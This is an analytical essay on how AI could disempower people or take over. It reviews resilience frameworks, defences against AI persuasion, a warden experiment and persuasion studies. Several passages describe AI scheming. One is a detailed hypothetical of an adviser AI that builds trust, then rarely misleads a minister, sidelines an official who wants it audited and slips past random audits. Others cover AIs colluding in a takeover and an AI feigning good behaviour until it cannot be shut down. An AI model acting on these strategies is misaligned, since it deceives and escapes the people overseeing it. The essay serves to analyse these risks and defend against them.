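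People influence what the economy produces by spending their wages. A café sells the coffee its customers like because they have wages to spend on it. For over a century, about 60% of American GDP has gone to pay for labour, and consumer spending makes up around 70% of GDP. If AI does the work, most people lose those wages and much of their influence over what the economy produces. Companies that insist on close human oversight lose business to companies that don't. People also stop training for jobs they expect AI to take, which makes AI more likely to take those jobs.

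This needn't feel like a disaster, because people could live well on investments or a basic income while AI systems made most of the economic decisions. In the worse version, AI businesses outbid people for land and energy until people can't afford even basic goods, although the economy is booming. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) adds a likely earlier stage, in which people lose out to teams of humans and AI assistants. If the assistants shape what those teams produce, important work could drift from human values while still carrying a person's name.

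Culture has depended on people to hold and spread ideas, so an ideology that ruined its followers tended to disappear along with them. This protection was never very good, but it limited the damage. An AI can write a story, recommend it and discuss it with other AIs, so an idea could spread without benefiting any human community. Kulveit and colleagues give the early example of Sydney, a moody and sometimes hostile personality that Microsoft's Bing chatbot developed in 2023. People wrote about Sydney online, the articles ended up in training data, and other companies' models can now imitate it after a few lines of prompting. Sydney did little harm, but AI could produce more compelling conspiracy theories, or more absorbing companions, faster than people learn to cope with them.

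States need people as taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Kulveit and colleagues compare a state funded by taxes from AI companies to an oil-funded state, which can often ignore its citizens. Even a dictator needs soldiers, who can refuse to fire on a crowd. An AI security force might not refuse, and it might predict a protest and break it up before it started. Elections could continue, but politicians would rely on AI for advice on which laws to pass, how to write them and what the existing ones mean.

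Normally people might use one of these systems to correct another, for instance by having the state tax AI companies and share out the money. Kulveit and colleagues see two problems with this. First, influence also runs the other way, as when tobacco companies used their wealth to shape policy and public attitudes. Second, a correction can move the problem to another system. Citizens who live on state payments lose the influence they had as taxpayers, and the state gains power over them. If the state polices AI-made culture instead, it gains power over what citizens believe.

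*Memetic Capture* (2026) puts culture first in this process because culture is where people form the values they use to govern everything else. It cites social media algorithms as proof that this has already begun, including by shifting election results. That claim is stronger than the argument requires. Kulveit and colleagues allow that the process could start in any of the three systems, which seems more plausible, since a company can replace its staff before anyone's values have changed.

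Aligning the AI properly would prevent Agent-5's plan, but it might not prevent gradual disempowerment. In Kulveit and colleagues' account, every AI could do exactly what its owner asked and people could still lose power, because each owner has reasons to hand a little more of it to AI. Premise 3 also becomes unnecessary, since no AI has to foresee the defences and avoid them. *The Veto Variable* (2026) treats the two as independent routes to the same result, in which people keep their formal authority but can no longer exercise it effectively. The philosopher Bales, whose work *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) discusses, calls part of this disenfranchisement, meaning that AI systems play the key role in deciding humanity's future. He distinguishes it from domination, in which they actively exercise power over people.

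Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that people would fight back. He argues that Kulveit and colleagues include feedback that speeds disempowerment up but none that slows it down, such as protest, political movements or a change in public opinion. People have often resisted technologies or redirected them. This is a good objection to the idea that disempowerment would proceed smoothly, but Jedlička doesn't show that the resistance would win. Kulveit and colleagues do consider resistance, but they expect competition to replace people who resist with people who don't, and AI policing to weaken protest. Such policing would come late, however, and until then strikes and elections would keep most of their force. Sienicki and Sienicki add that handing over decisions isn't permanent disempowerment as long as people have replacements for the AI and institutions that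 can reverse the handover.

Physical resilience offers very little protection here because there is no shock to withstand. Over 15 years, a city with clean air, secure software and backup power could hand its planning, tax collection and policing to AI systems that each do a better job than the office they replace. Its air filters would not slow this down. Its secure software might even speed it up, because officials will hand over more work to a system they believe nobody can hack. The backup generators would help only if the city's staff still knew how to do the work themselves, and otherwise would mainly keep the AI running.

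## The case for extending resilience to information and decision-making

A city could prepare for losing its AI much as a hospital prepares for losing its computers. Its tax office, for example, might switch its AI off for a week every year and have staff do the work without it. This would be resilience in the ordinary sense, and it would address the weakness the critics point to. Supporters of a broader approach therefore agree with the critics about current practice but think resilience could do more than the critics believe.

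### A narrow practice

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) argues that AI safety work has concentrated almost entirely on prevention and alignment. It recommends that governments maintain the physical and institutional conditions for containing an AI, however capable it becomes. It also recommends preparing for the harm that containment would do, for instance if governments had to shut down critical infrastructure in an emergency. These preparations would reduce dependence on AI, which matters because a government can't credibly threaten to switch off an AI if its hospitals can't get through a week without it.

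The indicators researchers have developed show how narrow work on resilience is in practice. *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to rate how well a country could cope with the risks of advanced AI. Its indicators cover a country's vulnerability and its ability to cope right after a shock and adapt over the longer term. The paper develops them for only two kinds of risk, cyberattacks and chemical or biological attacks. A country does well if it has plenty of security professionals, installs software fixes quickly and stockpiles medicines. Some general indicators cover democracy and the impartiality of public services, but none measures how many decisions officials have handed to AI.

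Gandhi and colleagues meant the two risks as examples and want others to add more. They considered a category for loss of control but thought the definitions were still too undeveloped. This is a real difficulty, because it is much harder to measure how often a minister thinks for herself than to count vaccine doses. Even the easier categories were hard to apply when they tried the method on Australia, because nobody had defined how resilient a country should be.

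The broader idea of resilience in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* also includes rules that keep a human involved in an AI's decisions. But the report calls current efforts "uneven and largely untested", so the idea has had little effect so far.

### Avoid, defend, remedy

In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) make the most developed attempt to apply resilience to decision-making. They assume that an AI capability exists and has spread, and ask how society could reduce the harm. They call measures that do this adaptation, and define resilience as a society's capacity to keep finding new measures, putting them in place and checking whether they work.

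*Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI*, a plainer account of the same framework, compares this to road safety. Road deaths began to fall around 1970 even though the number of vehicles kept growing. People had added seatbelts, speed limits and campaigns against drink-driving without making the cars themselves slower.

In the framework, harm from AI has five stages. Somebody develops a capability, it spreads, somebody uses it in a risky way, the use causes an initial harm, and that harm leads to a wider impact. Adaptation can work at the last three stages. For example, a criminal might use AI to write emails that trick a company's staff into giving away their passwords. The company can make this harder to attempt by keeping staff contact details private, which Bernardi and colleagues call avoidance. Training staff to recognise such emails is defence, because it makes the attempt less likely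 to succeed. If a password is stolen anyway, compensating the victims is a remedy.

Bernardi and colleagues apply the same stages to losing control to AI decision-makers. The risky use is institutions relying more on AI because it seems cheaper or better than people, which can happen without a criminal. AI might eventually replace company directors, policymakers and military commanders. As its work gets harder for people to check, institutions also start to rely on AI auditors. The initial harm comes when AI makes high-stakes decisions on a large scale and nobody can oversee them effectively. The impact might be a few terrible decisions by a system that is better than people on average or, if the AI is misaligned, a permanent loss of control.

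At the avoidance stage, regulators could forbid automation in certain important roles until the AI had proved trustworthy, much as they require trials of a new drug. As a defence, the law could require a human to approve certain decisions, as a 2023 American bill proposed for nuclear launches. Auditors could check an AI's decisions before anyone acted on them, other people could try to fool the auditors, and whistleblowers could have legal protection. As a remedy, an agency could remove a harmful AI from its role, much as competition authorities act against companies that harm consumers. Institutions could also share incident reports to reveal patterns too faint for any one of them to notice.

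Unlike air filters, these measures would work against a takeover that doesn't involve an attack. They apply when an AI gains authority. Most would be useful even if no AI were seeking power, so they would also help against gradual disempowerment.

But the analogy with drugs and emails fails in two ways. First, a drug doesn't behave differently because it is in a trial, whereas Agent-5 in AI 2027 behaves well for as long as people could still shut it down. A trial would show that such an AI was competent, but not that it was trustworthy. Second, the harm is harder to notice. A company usually finds out that someone has emptied its bank account, but nothing visible happens when a minister stops being able to judge her AI's advice. Even if an agency notices the harm, it can remove the AI only while it still has more power than the AI does.

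Bernardi and colleagues partly anticipate this, noting that AI's role in causing harm is often indirect and that some damage could become permanent if it goes unchecked even briefly. They don't claim that their specific suggestions would work, and they don't want anyone to use adaptation as a reason to neglect safeguards on the AI itself. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* adds that people could recover from a loss of control only if every important level of society had systems that could absorb failures and rebuild. Designing such safeguards would not guarantee that institutions adopt and use them.

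### Measuring what companies contribute

An AI agent is a system that plans and carries out tasks using tools such as a web browser. The companies that supply agents decide how much freedom an agent has by default and how easily a customer can stop it. Simons, Saeri and colleagues (2026) therefore adapted Gandhi and colleagues' method to these companies in *Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience*.

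The 16 indicators fall into four groups. Four concern vulnerability: how widely the company's agents are used, how much they may do without approval, how far the company presents them as human-like workers, and what limits it places on their use. Four concern coping, such as whether somebody can halt an agent quickly and whether it keeps records that people can review. Six concern adaptation, including tests by outsiders and danger thresholds set in advance. The last two concern changes that would strengthen society for longer, such as defensive AI tools that the company shares with others.

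Simons and colleagues count customers' dependence on a technology as a condition for later failures, so an agent that works perfectly can still add to vulnerability. This brings the critics' concern into the measurement. They also value some of the friction in human organisations, where people's different backgrounds and personalities slow the group down but help it notice mistakes. A swarm of similar agents might finish a harmful project before anyone objected.

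A test of the method on Microsoft used 142 excerpts from 21 public documents. Coverage was good for resilience measures that also help to sell products, such as verifiable agent identities, capability testing and security tools. It was weaker for commitments that could cost money, such as emergency shutdowns, firm limits and compensation for people harmed by agents. The documents describe a path from AI assistants to highly autonomous "digital workers". Microsoft puts AI that could fully automate AI research in its highest risk tier, but that rating leads to further review and safeguards rather than a ban.

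The method can show what a company has and hasn't publicly promised, but not whether its safeguards exist in practice or work. One company might be very good at halting runaway agents but never publish how, while another might publish a good procedure that nobody follows. Simons and colleagues suggest checking whether companies with better coverage have fewer or milder incidents. Until someone does this, a high score is weak evidence of safety. Although they discuss dependence, none of their indicators directly measures whether a customer could go back to working without the agents.

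### Buterin's defences against persuasion

Rules that require human approval don't help much if an AI can convince the human to approve. In *My response to AI 2027*, Buterin proposes addressing this with a less uniform information environment and AI that is loyal to its user.

Buterin thinks the internet is already splitting up as people leave the few large platforms, and he welcomes this even though the process is chaotic. A more divided internet can make it harder for an AI to deceive many people at once. If all of a country's officials get their news through one AI-run service, an AI that controls the service can mislead them all with one story. If they use 50 services with different owners and different software, the AI has to mislead each service without the others noticing. In *AI With Us, Not Without Us*, Buterin (2026) still objected to a future of enormous data centres that all run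 copies of the same thing.

Variety alone doesn't help an official who is talking to a very persuasive AI, so Buterin also wants everyone to have an AI on their own device that watches for manipulation. Early versions exist, such as a Taiwanese app that checks messages on the user's phone. He expects people to pay for such tools because they want protection from scams. A user facing a superintelligent persuader would then have help from an AI that was only "slightly less" superintelligent.

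Equipping everybody would be very hard within AI 2027's timeline of a few years. Buterin's fallback is to equip the people who make the most important decisions: politicians, civil servants, and programmers and others at certain companies. He says many of them already consult several AIs before making decisions.

The fallback needs far fewer analysts, but it gives up some of the benefit. Buterin's biological defences depend on ordinary landlords and school boards wanting clean air, and the fallback would not help them. A small programme would also have few suppliers, so an AI that gained influence over one could reach much of the government at once.

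*Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (2026) suggests measures that would help people who have no such analyst. AI systems could show clearly how certain a statement is, and a public log could record important changes to a model and the false answers its developer has withdrawn. The paper also calls for society to support people who produce original, carefully examined knowledge. Even a loyal analyst would need such people, because it has to check the persuader's claims against something the persuader didn't write.

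### A test of an AI guard

Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Wardens*, tested something close to Buterin's loyal analyst. They had 120 people decide, with an AI's advice, which of two candidates to hire, which files to let a coding agent see, which strategy to present to a board and which fund to invest in. In half of each person's decisions, the adviser had a hidden aim, such as getting the weaker candidate hired. For some participants, a second AI, called a warden, read the conversation and sent them private warnings, but it could not block anything the adviser wrote.

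Without a warden, people chose what the manipulative adviser wanted 65.4% of the time, although some might have done so anyway. With a warden, the figure was 30.4%. The warden was an older and weaker model than the adviser. This is encouraging for Buterin's proposal, because his analyst would also be weaker than the persuader. In simulations where AIs also played the users, a weak warden provided most of the benefit. The adviser succeeded in 34.7% of cases with no warden, 13.5% with a weak one and 10.8% with one as capable as itself.

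The warden did worst on decisions that were a matter of judgement. In the hiring task, the adviser's success fell by only 19 percentage points, which was not statistically significant, compared with 38 to 45 points in the other tasks. The warden also gave false alarms there, flagging an honest discussion of the candidates' strengths and weaknesses as manipulation. Across all four tasks, honest advisers succeeded 8.6 percentage points less often when a warden was present. Ministers spend much of their time on decisions like hiring, and a minister who got too many false alarms might switch the warden off.

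An adviser that succeeds 30% of the time could also try again. If it had five chances to push the same decision through and each attempt was independent, at least one would succeed with a probability of:

1 − 0.7⁵ = 83%

In reality the attempts wouldn't be independent, because a person who caught the adviser once would probably trust it less afterwards. This is a good reason for a warden to keep a record of past warnings. But the experiment used short conversations with a stranger, so it can't show how people would react to a warning about an adviser that had served them well for a year. Wachowiak and colleagues also chose a warden with no hidden aim of its own, which a government facing misaligned AI could not take for granted.

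### Who would build the defences

The main objection to information defences is that people would need AI to build them, and that AI might be the one they are guarding against. Demski raised this objection to Buterin's defensive technology. He added that more competition might not help, because even hundreds of leading AI companies would all train their AIs with similar methods on similar data.

Some evidence suggests that AIs from rival companies are less independent than they look. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no questions whose answers were later known. The models' errors had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82, where 1 would mean that they rose and fell exactly together. But any two sensible forecasters would show some correlation, because a surprising event makes everyone wrong in the same direction. Research described in *Inferred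 Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) provides better evidence. It found that models from different companies picked the same wrong answer more often than chance would predict.

Shared mistakes weaken Buterin's point about officials who consult several AIs. If three AIs make the same mistake, an official who asks all three will feel more confident in the wrong answer than one who asked only one. Shared mistakes don't show, however, that AIs share goals or would conspire.

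Davidson's comparison with human experts might catch an AI that withholds good work, but Kokotajlo mainly doubts that the company would then respond. He expects its employees to be unable to tell an evil AI from a reasonable one whose priorities differ somewhat from theirs. Some would conclude that it was evil, but too few to get the others to act. In the race ending, for example, the committee votes to keep using Agent-4.

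This problem is as much about agreement as detection, so a rule made in advance might help. For example, the company could decide before the test that if the AI missed more than three of the experts' ten best ideas, another team would take over the work and the AI would lose access to it. Nobody would then have to prove that the AI was evil. People who didn't yet depend on the AI would need to make the rule, and the weak coverage of firm limits in Microsoft's documents suggests that companies are reluctant to bind themselves in this way.

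Thane Ruthenis, another participant in the discussion, thinks no tool from a misaligned superintelligence could be safe. Even if people demanded a mathematical proof, he argues, the AI would exploit errors in the proof-checking software or in the way people understood the result. If he is right, people can safely use only what they made before such an AI existed or can make without it. They would still have some of the defences in this section, such as human approval, paper records and a yearly week without AI.

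Eli Lifland, who helped write AI 2027, thinks it may matter more whether people learn to test an AI's alignment than whether they can build an aligned one themselves. A misaligned AI would then have to keep people from discovering a good test, possibly for years. He expects a superintelligence to manage this, but having to do so could seriously constrain an AI only somewhat more capable than people.

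### Would the AIs stay united?

Using rival AIs to check each other works only if they don't collude. Finnveden fears that AIs with entirely different histories could all turn out misaligned, and would then overthrow humanity together and share the gains. Davidson hopes that one of them would accept a deal from humans and inform on the rest.

He argued that AIs can talk to people about as easily as to each other. He compared AIs planning a takeover with revolutionaries, who often turn on one another once they have destroyed the rule of law. He added that a few people might be able to make a good enough offer without all of humanity agreeing to it.

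Finnveden replied that the AIs don't need to trust each other's promises if they arrange for each to keep some bargaining power after the takeover. He thinks a few people would find it hard to offer the same assurance, because they can't give an AI legal rights that later governments are unlikely to reverse. Even if a large offer would prevent a takeover, he thinks there is a less than 50% chance that humans would make it.

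Whether an AI would inform on the others depends largely on what it wants. Suppose, with invented numbers, that three misaligned AIs have a 90% chance of taking over together and would share everything equally. Each can expect 0.9 × 1/3 = 30% of all future resources. If humans offer an informer 10%, an AI that wants as much as possible will refuse, however much it trusts them. If they offer 80%, as another participant suggested, it will accept if it thinks the chance that they keep their word is above 38%, since 0.38 × 0.8 is about 30%. But an AI that would be satisfied with 5% gains nothing from a larger share, so it would accept even 10% if it thought humans were more likely to keep their word than the takeover was to succeed.

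Davidson's case is strongest when the AIs have modest wants and the humans have a record of keeping promises to AIs. Ruthenis thinks that humans couldn't enforce any deal with a superintelligence, and that it would betray them once it no longer needed them. This is a serious problem for a deal that makes one AI supreme, but less so for one that lets people shut down all the suspect AIs while they still can.

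People would also have to know whether to believe an informer. Finnveden expects that once AIs are capable enough, people won't be able to judge which group of AIs is telling the truth. Davidson answered that some evidence would be easy to understand, such as a record of an AI trying to copy itself out of the company. He accepted that AIs might choose plans too complicated for an informer to explain, but pointed out that this would limit their options.

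### A trustworthy rival and its owner

These arguments depend on whether people would have a trustworthy AI nearly as capable as the one they are defending against. Buterin himself says that defence is unrealistic if one developer gets far ahead and nobody keeps up. Kokotajlo thinks this would happen. He objected even to the fallback of giving such an AI only to key decision-makers, because in his scenario no rival company has an AI analyst that is both good enough and trustworthy. China's DeepCent may have one that is good enough, but it is misaligned too, and American leaders wouldn't and shouldn't trust it.

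Kokotajlo would be more optimistic if several American companies stayed within three months of the leader. Even then, he expects the extra work of making an AI safe to put a careful company more than three months behind. Wachowiak and colleagues' results suggest that a guard can be useful without being nearly as capable as the persuader, at least with today's models. If that remained true, the conditions Buterin needs would be less unlikely than Kokotajlo thinks. But the persuader in that experiment was a modest commercial model, and nobody can yet run the test with a superintelligence.

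A capable analyst would also have to serve its user. In *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents*, Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar (2025) expect the first successful agents to serve the companies that run them instead. Large platforms already have the users, the data and billions of dollars invested in AI. An agent also learns about its user over the years, so switching means starting again with one that doesn't know them. This dependence would give the company growing power over the user, even if the AI had no goals of its own.

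An AI agent could serve someone else's interests without its user ever noticing. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) gives the example of a shopping agent with secret instructions to favour certain sellers. It buys what the user asked for within the budget, so nothing seems wrong, but it never shows them a cheaper offer. An AI analyst working for a minister could leave out an argument in the same way, and it would have an obvious reason to if it came from the company whose AI the minister wanted to check.

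Kapoor and colleagues want agents that answer only to their users and run on the users' own machines or in a private, encrypted part of the cloud. To make this possible, they call for public access to computing power and to capable models that the platforms don't own, common technical standards, and rules that stop platforms from shutting out competitors. This is close to Buterin's plan, and it would deal with secret instructions from a company but not with misalignment, because an AI keeps the goals that training gave it wherever it runs. Kokotajlo's first objection to Buterin's loyal AI was that in the race ending nobody learns how to make an AI loyal to anyone.

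Both men want more time, and Kokotajlo has since co-written *AI 2040: Plan A*, which Lawfare describes as a policy path to delay. A delay would let people build and test loyal analysts while the strongest AIs were still weak enough to check. People would have to keep improving these analysts afterwards, which would require either human researchers who could still do the work or an earlier analyst they had good reason to trust.

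## How far AI can persuade the people who hold power

The better an AI could persuade ministers who have no loyal analyst, the more they need one. In large experiments, AI has changed people's minds more than campaign advertisements or champion debaters did. But the participants were members of the public who gave an opinion after a short conversation. A takeover would require a few powerful people to make the wrong decision repeatedly while advisers and rivals watched them.

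### Conversations with voters

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), later published in *Science*, reports the largest experiments. In them, 76,977 adults in the UK talked to one of 19 AI models about one of 707 political issues. Each person rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after chatting with an AI that argued for one side. The effect is the difference between their average rating afterwards and that of a control group, which had no persuasive conversation. If the control group averages 50 and the others average 60, the effect is 10 points, which could mean that everybody's rating changed a little or that a few people's changed a lot.

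AI models told only to be as persuasive as possible shifted opinions by 8.3 points. Telling them to concentrate on facts and evidence raised this to 10.6. Chatting with GPT-4o changed opinions 41% more than reading a 200-word message it had written. Giving the AI information about someone's views or background added less than half a point on average, although many people fear that AI will exploit each voter's weaknesses.

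Larger models were only slightly more persuasive. Training with ten times as much computing power added about 1.6 points, so a thousandfold increase would add about 5 if the trend continued. The method of training could matter more. Two versions of GPT-4o that were probably the same size differed by 3.5 points. In another test, a second AI predicted which of at least 12 draft replies would be most persuasive, and the model sent that one. With this help, a small, freely available model was at least as persuasive as one version of GPT-4o. Limiting access to the largest models would therefore not prevent most people from using persuasive AI.

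Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that an AI combining all the methods that worked could shift opinions by 15.9 points, or 26.5 among people who disagreed at the start. About 30% of its factual claims would be inaccurate, compared with 16% in the average conversation. The false claims were probably a by-product of making so many claims, because telling a model to make things up did not make it more persuasive.

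In a *Nature* study, Hause Lin and colleagues tested how well AI could persuade people about candidates instead of issues. About two months before the 2024 American election, 2,306 people exchanged three rounds of messages with an AI that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. Waldron (2026), in *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters*, reports that the pro-Harris AI moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris, roughly four times the effect of advertisements tested in earlier elections. The pro-Trump AI moved likely Harris voters only 1.5 points towards Trump. In Canada and Poland, the effect on opponents was about 10 points. A Massachusetts experiment on legalising psychedelic drugs found an effect of more than 10 points, according to Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*. Perhaps Americans had already made up their minds about Trump and Harris, and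 people are easier to persuade on questions they have thought about less. If so, governments are vulnerable, because ministers decide many technical questions they have hardly thought about.

Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) points out that these participants knew the AI would try to persuade them. That may have made them wary, but they had also agreed to listen, which most voters would not do.

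Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) compared AI with advertisements more directly in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, which tested seven newer models on 19,145 people. Talking to an AI added 20 percentage points to the share of people who thought illegal immigrants should qualify for lower college fees, and watching a short campaign video added 13.5. They measured opinions immediately afterwards, so the results don't show how long the effects lasted. They also found that the instruction to use facts doesn't help every model, and that it made GPT-4.1 clearly less persuasive.

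### AI against expert persuaders

A skilled human is a harder test for AI than a campaign video, because a human can answer questions. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared how well AI and several groups of people persuaded participants in 18,978 text conversations about British policy or a charity. The participants weren't told whether they were talking to a human or an AI.

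The toughest opponents were 56 debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. Four were world champions. The debaters chose the ten policy positions that everyone would argue for, had about eight hours of paid research time and could win up to £1,000. A second group was roughly the top tenth of the 1,154 entrants in a persuasion tournament. A third was professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm, who had typically had about 10,000 canvassing conversations. The table shows how far each group moved opinion, compared with an AI chat about something unrelated to politics.

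| Persuader | Average effect (points) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Best performers from the tournament | 7.2 |
| Champion debaters | 8.3 |
| Champion debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI limited to human speed and message length | about 10 |
| AI | about 13 |

For the coaching, 43 of the debaters spent two four-hour sessions with a tool that showed them what the AI would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. They used more facts afterwards, but their results improved too little to rule out chance. None of the 275 individuals in the first two experiments had an estimated effect above the AI's average.

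The AI seems to have won by saying more. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited it to the debaters' speed and length, it made about 12 factual claims per conversation instead of 37 and did no better than the coached debaters. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. People were also very bad at noticing falsehoods. Whether they thought their partner had made things up had almost no relation to the share of the partner's claims that were false.

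A minister could remove much of this advantage by insisting on one-page briefings. But the AI would then select the few facts to include, and the minister would be less likely to notice what was missing.

AI could also change what people did, not just what they wrote in surveys. After talking to either an AI or a canvasser, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers raised the average gift by about 7p and AI by about 21p, even though the canvassers came from a firm that had spent seven years raising money for that charity. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), between 22% and 61% of people picked a sponsored book, depending on the version of the experiment, compared with 20% expected by chance. The stakes were small in both cases.

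Most of the influence fades. In the *Nature* study, about a third of the effect remained after a month. In the earlier experiments in *Science*, 36–42% of GPT-4o's effect remained. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again, five to ten months after the policy conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. People who got a new chance to donate about four and a half months later gave about the same amount whether they had talked to an AI, a canvasser or neither.

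### From an opinion to a decision

Persuasion would matter even if its effect faded, provided that someone acted on it quickly. A minister who signs a ten-year contract soon after being persuaded is still committed to it if she changes her mind months later. But a takeover also depends on decisions that people could reverse. In AI 2027, officials have more than two years to reconsider.

One statistic from the expert experiments comes closer to measuring a decision. Among people who opposed a policy at the start, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24–34% after talking to a human. Suppose a takeover needed ten decisions from one official, who was opposed each time and had a 48% chance of being won over. If the decisions were independent, the AI would get all ten with a probability of:

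0.48¹⁰ = 0.06%, or about 1 in 1,500

Now suppose (this number is invented) that she normally follows her AI's advice, and does so 95% of the time:

0.95¹⁰ = 60%

Real decisions wouldn't be independent, and she wouldn't oppose all of them. But the comparison suggests that an AI would gain far more from being the adviser she usually follows than from being very good at arguing with her.

Officials also differ from survey participants in ways that could help them resist persuasion. They have staff who can check a claim, rivals eager to expose a mistake, and often a rule that makes them wait before deciding. Some know their subject well, although this may protect them less than expected. The AI's lead over human persuaders was 7.0 points among people who knew less about an issue and 5.4 among those who knew more. Both groups were members of the public, so a specialist's knowledge might reduce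 the lead further.

Vargiu and Nai also caution that outside an experiment, people choose whether to talk to an AI, hear many competing messages and can ignore whatever they like. These conditions seriously limit how far AI can persuade voters. They matter less for an official whose AI drafts her letters and summarises her reading, because she talks to it all day for other reasons.

### An adviser that is nearly always right

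The most worrying argument about persuasion is therefore that an AI could earn people's trust by being right about almost everything, then mislead them on the few decisions it cares about. It wouldn't need to be especially eloquent to do this.

Imagine that a minister's AI adviser tries to get her to stop listening to a senior official who keeps asking for the AI to be audited. The AI summarises her papers every morning, and it makes the official's memos shorter and duller than he wrote them. When she asks for the case in his favour, it gives her the weakest version. Her chief of staff, who gets his information from the same AI, also thinks the official has become difficult. She may feel uneasy, but last winter she overruled the AI about hospital staffing, regretted it, and decided to listen to it more carefully next time.

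The minister also has reasons not to check the AI's advice too closely. Checking takes time, so a minister who double-checks everything will get less done than a rival who trusts the AI. As long as the AI is honest about nearly everything, the rival will usually look like the better minister. Nothing marks the dishonest advice as different, even if it is surprising, because the AI has already told her plenty of surprising things that turned out to be true.

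An audit could easily miss the few bad cases. Suppose the AI makes 1,000 recommendations a year and deliberately misleads her on three. Her department checks 5% of them at random, which is 50. The chance that the sample includes even one of the three is about:

1 − 0.95³ = 14%

Even if the auditors found a deliberate error, they might not recognise it as deliberate. An honest AI that made 1,000 recommendations a year and was wrong 2% of the time would make 20 mistakes, and a deliberate error would look like one of those. Checking all of the most important recommendations would work much better than checking a random sample, but only if people could tell in advance which ones were important, and a recommendation that sidelined one official might not look important.

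Some evidence supports parts of this argument. In the data-labelling experiment that Bengio and colleagues describe, people who already thought well of AI were less likely to correct its mistakes. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports that ChatGPT was less effective at talking people out of misconceptions about economics when they thought it was politically biased. These results suggest that trust changes how far people follow an AI, but neither shows what a year of good advice would do.

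The persuaders and their audiences in the 2026 experiments were strangers, and Hackenburg and colleagues warn that AI's lead might not hold against someone the audience already knows and trusts. An AI would struggle at first to compete with a chief of staff who had worked with a minister for 20 years. But after several years as the minister's most reliable adviser, the AI would have some of the same advantage over a newly appointed official who distrusted it.

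The AI would have to be careful, because a single exposed lie could destroy all the trust it had earned. It would want to mislead rarely and in ways that looked like honest mistakes. This would limit what it could achieve through persuasion, but not necessarily enough to prevent a takeover. A little influence over one close vote, like the one that keeps Agent-4 running, could help it more than hundreds of lies about less important matters.

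### The comparison with human advisers

Governments already depend on advisers whose aims differ from theirs. A general may exaggerate a military threat, an epidemiologist may worry too much about disease and too little about schools, and a treasury official's political views may bias every forecast. Politicians often trust such advisers too much or too little, which causes bad decisions but hasn't destroyed democracies. Sceptics therefore ask what an AI adviser could persuade a government to do that a human adviser couldn't.

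How far an AI system can persuade the people who hold power depends partly on how many of them it advises. A dishonest human adviser can mislead one minister while her colleagues listen to somebody else, but one AI system could advise thousands of officials on the same day. If its advice favoured a particular policy, the minister, her deputy and the department meant to scrutinise them might all hear the same case for it, and each would take the others' agreement as confirmation.

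How far AI can persuade people in power also depends on who evaluates the advice they get. A minister advised by a general can judge his advice for herself by asking what he stands to gain and inviting someone who disagrees with him. If she asks an AI to summarise the objections, compare the experts and judge who is biased, the AI is also doing the checks that used to protect her from bad advice.

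This answer is convincing only if the AI is very capable and officials rely on it for most of their thinking. If an AI wrote good memos but often got things wrong, the ordinary safeguards should work about as well on it as they do on a human specialist. Sceptics can accept this and still object to the word "persuasion". When ministers can no longer follow the issues even with rival advisers' help, they have to defer to the most competent adviser available, however well or badly it argues. The government then needs a trustworthy adviser, and teaching ministers to resist clever arguments won't provide one.

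That is mostly a disagreement about words, but it affects which defences are worth having. A tool that detects flattery or pressure would help against a manipulative salesman but do little against a calm, polite summary that leaves out one option. The AI guard in LLM Wardens had similar trouble with hiring decisions, where an adviser can slant a judgement without saying anything obviously false.

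Sceptics also expect AI companies to control what their systems say about the most sensitive questions, such as whether AI is misaligned. This would probably help with direct questions. But an AI could gain a lot from decisions that nobody treats as sensitive, like who gets promoted or which department runs the tax computers. And in AI 2027, the company fails to get honest answers about alignment even though it wants them.

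### Evidence against super-persuasion

Research on how people manipulate one another gives little support to the fear that an AI could talk almost anyone into almost anything. Getting someone to agree to a small favour makes them only slightly more likely to agree to a big one. Flattery makes people like the flatterer but doesn't reliably get him what he wants, and it can backfire if they notice it. Psychologists haven't found a class of brilliant manipulators either. People with ruthless personalities are, if anything, slightly less intelligent than average. There is also very little evidence that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica could steer voters using psychological profiles, as it notoriously claimed.

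A sceptic can reasonably conclude that changing someone's mind quickly is hard, and that AI mostly uses the same techniques as people, but with more patience and on a larger scale. The experiments with AI partly support this, since profiles of individual people added almost nothing, the effects were moderate, and most of them had gone within a year. But AI also beat the best human persuaders that researchers could find, so human performance is a limited guide to what AI can do. This evidence covers only AI models released by early 2026, and a superintelligence might know techniques that nobody has tried.

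People who check things for a living can also be hard to fool. In July 2026, an AI agent that the UK AI Security Institute was testing tried and failed to deceive a real software maintainer, according to the institute's *Incident Report*. However, the maintainer was dealing with an unexpected request from a stranger, whereas a minister would already be used to taking advice from their AI adviser.

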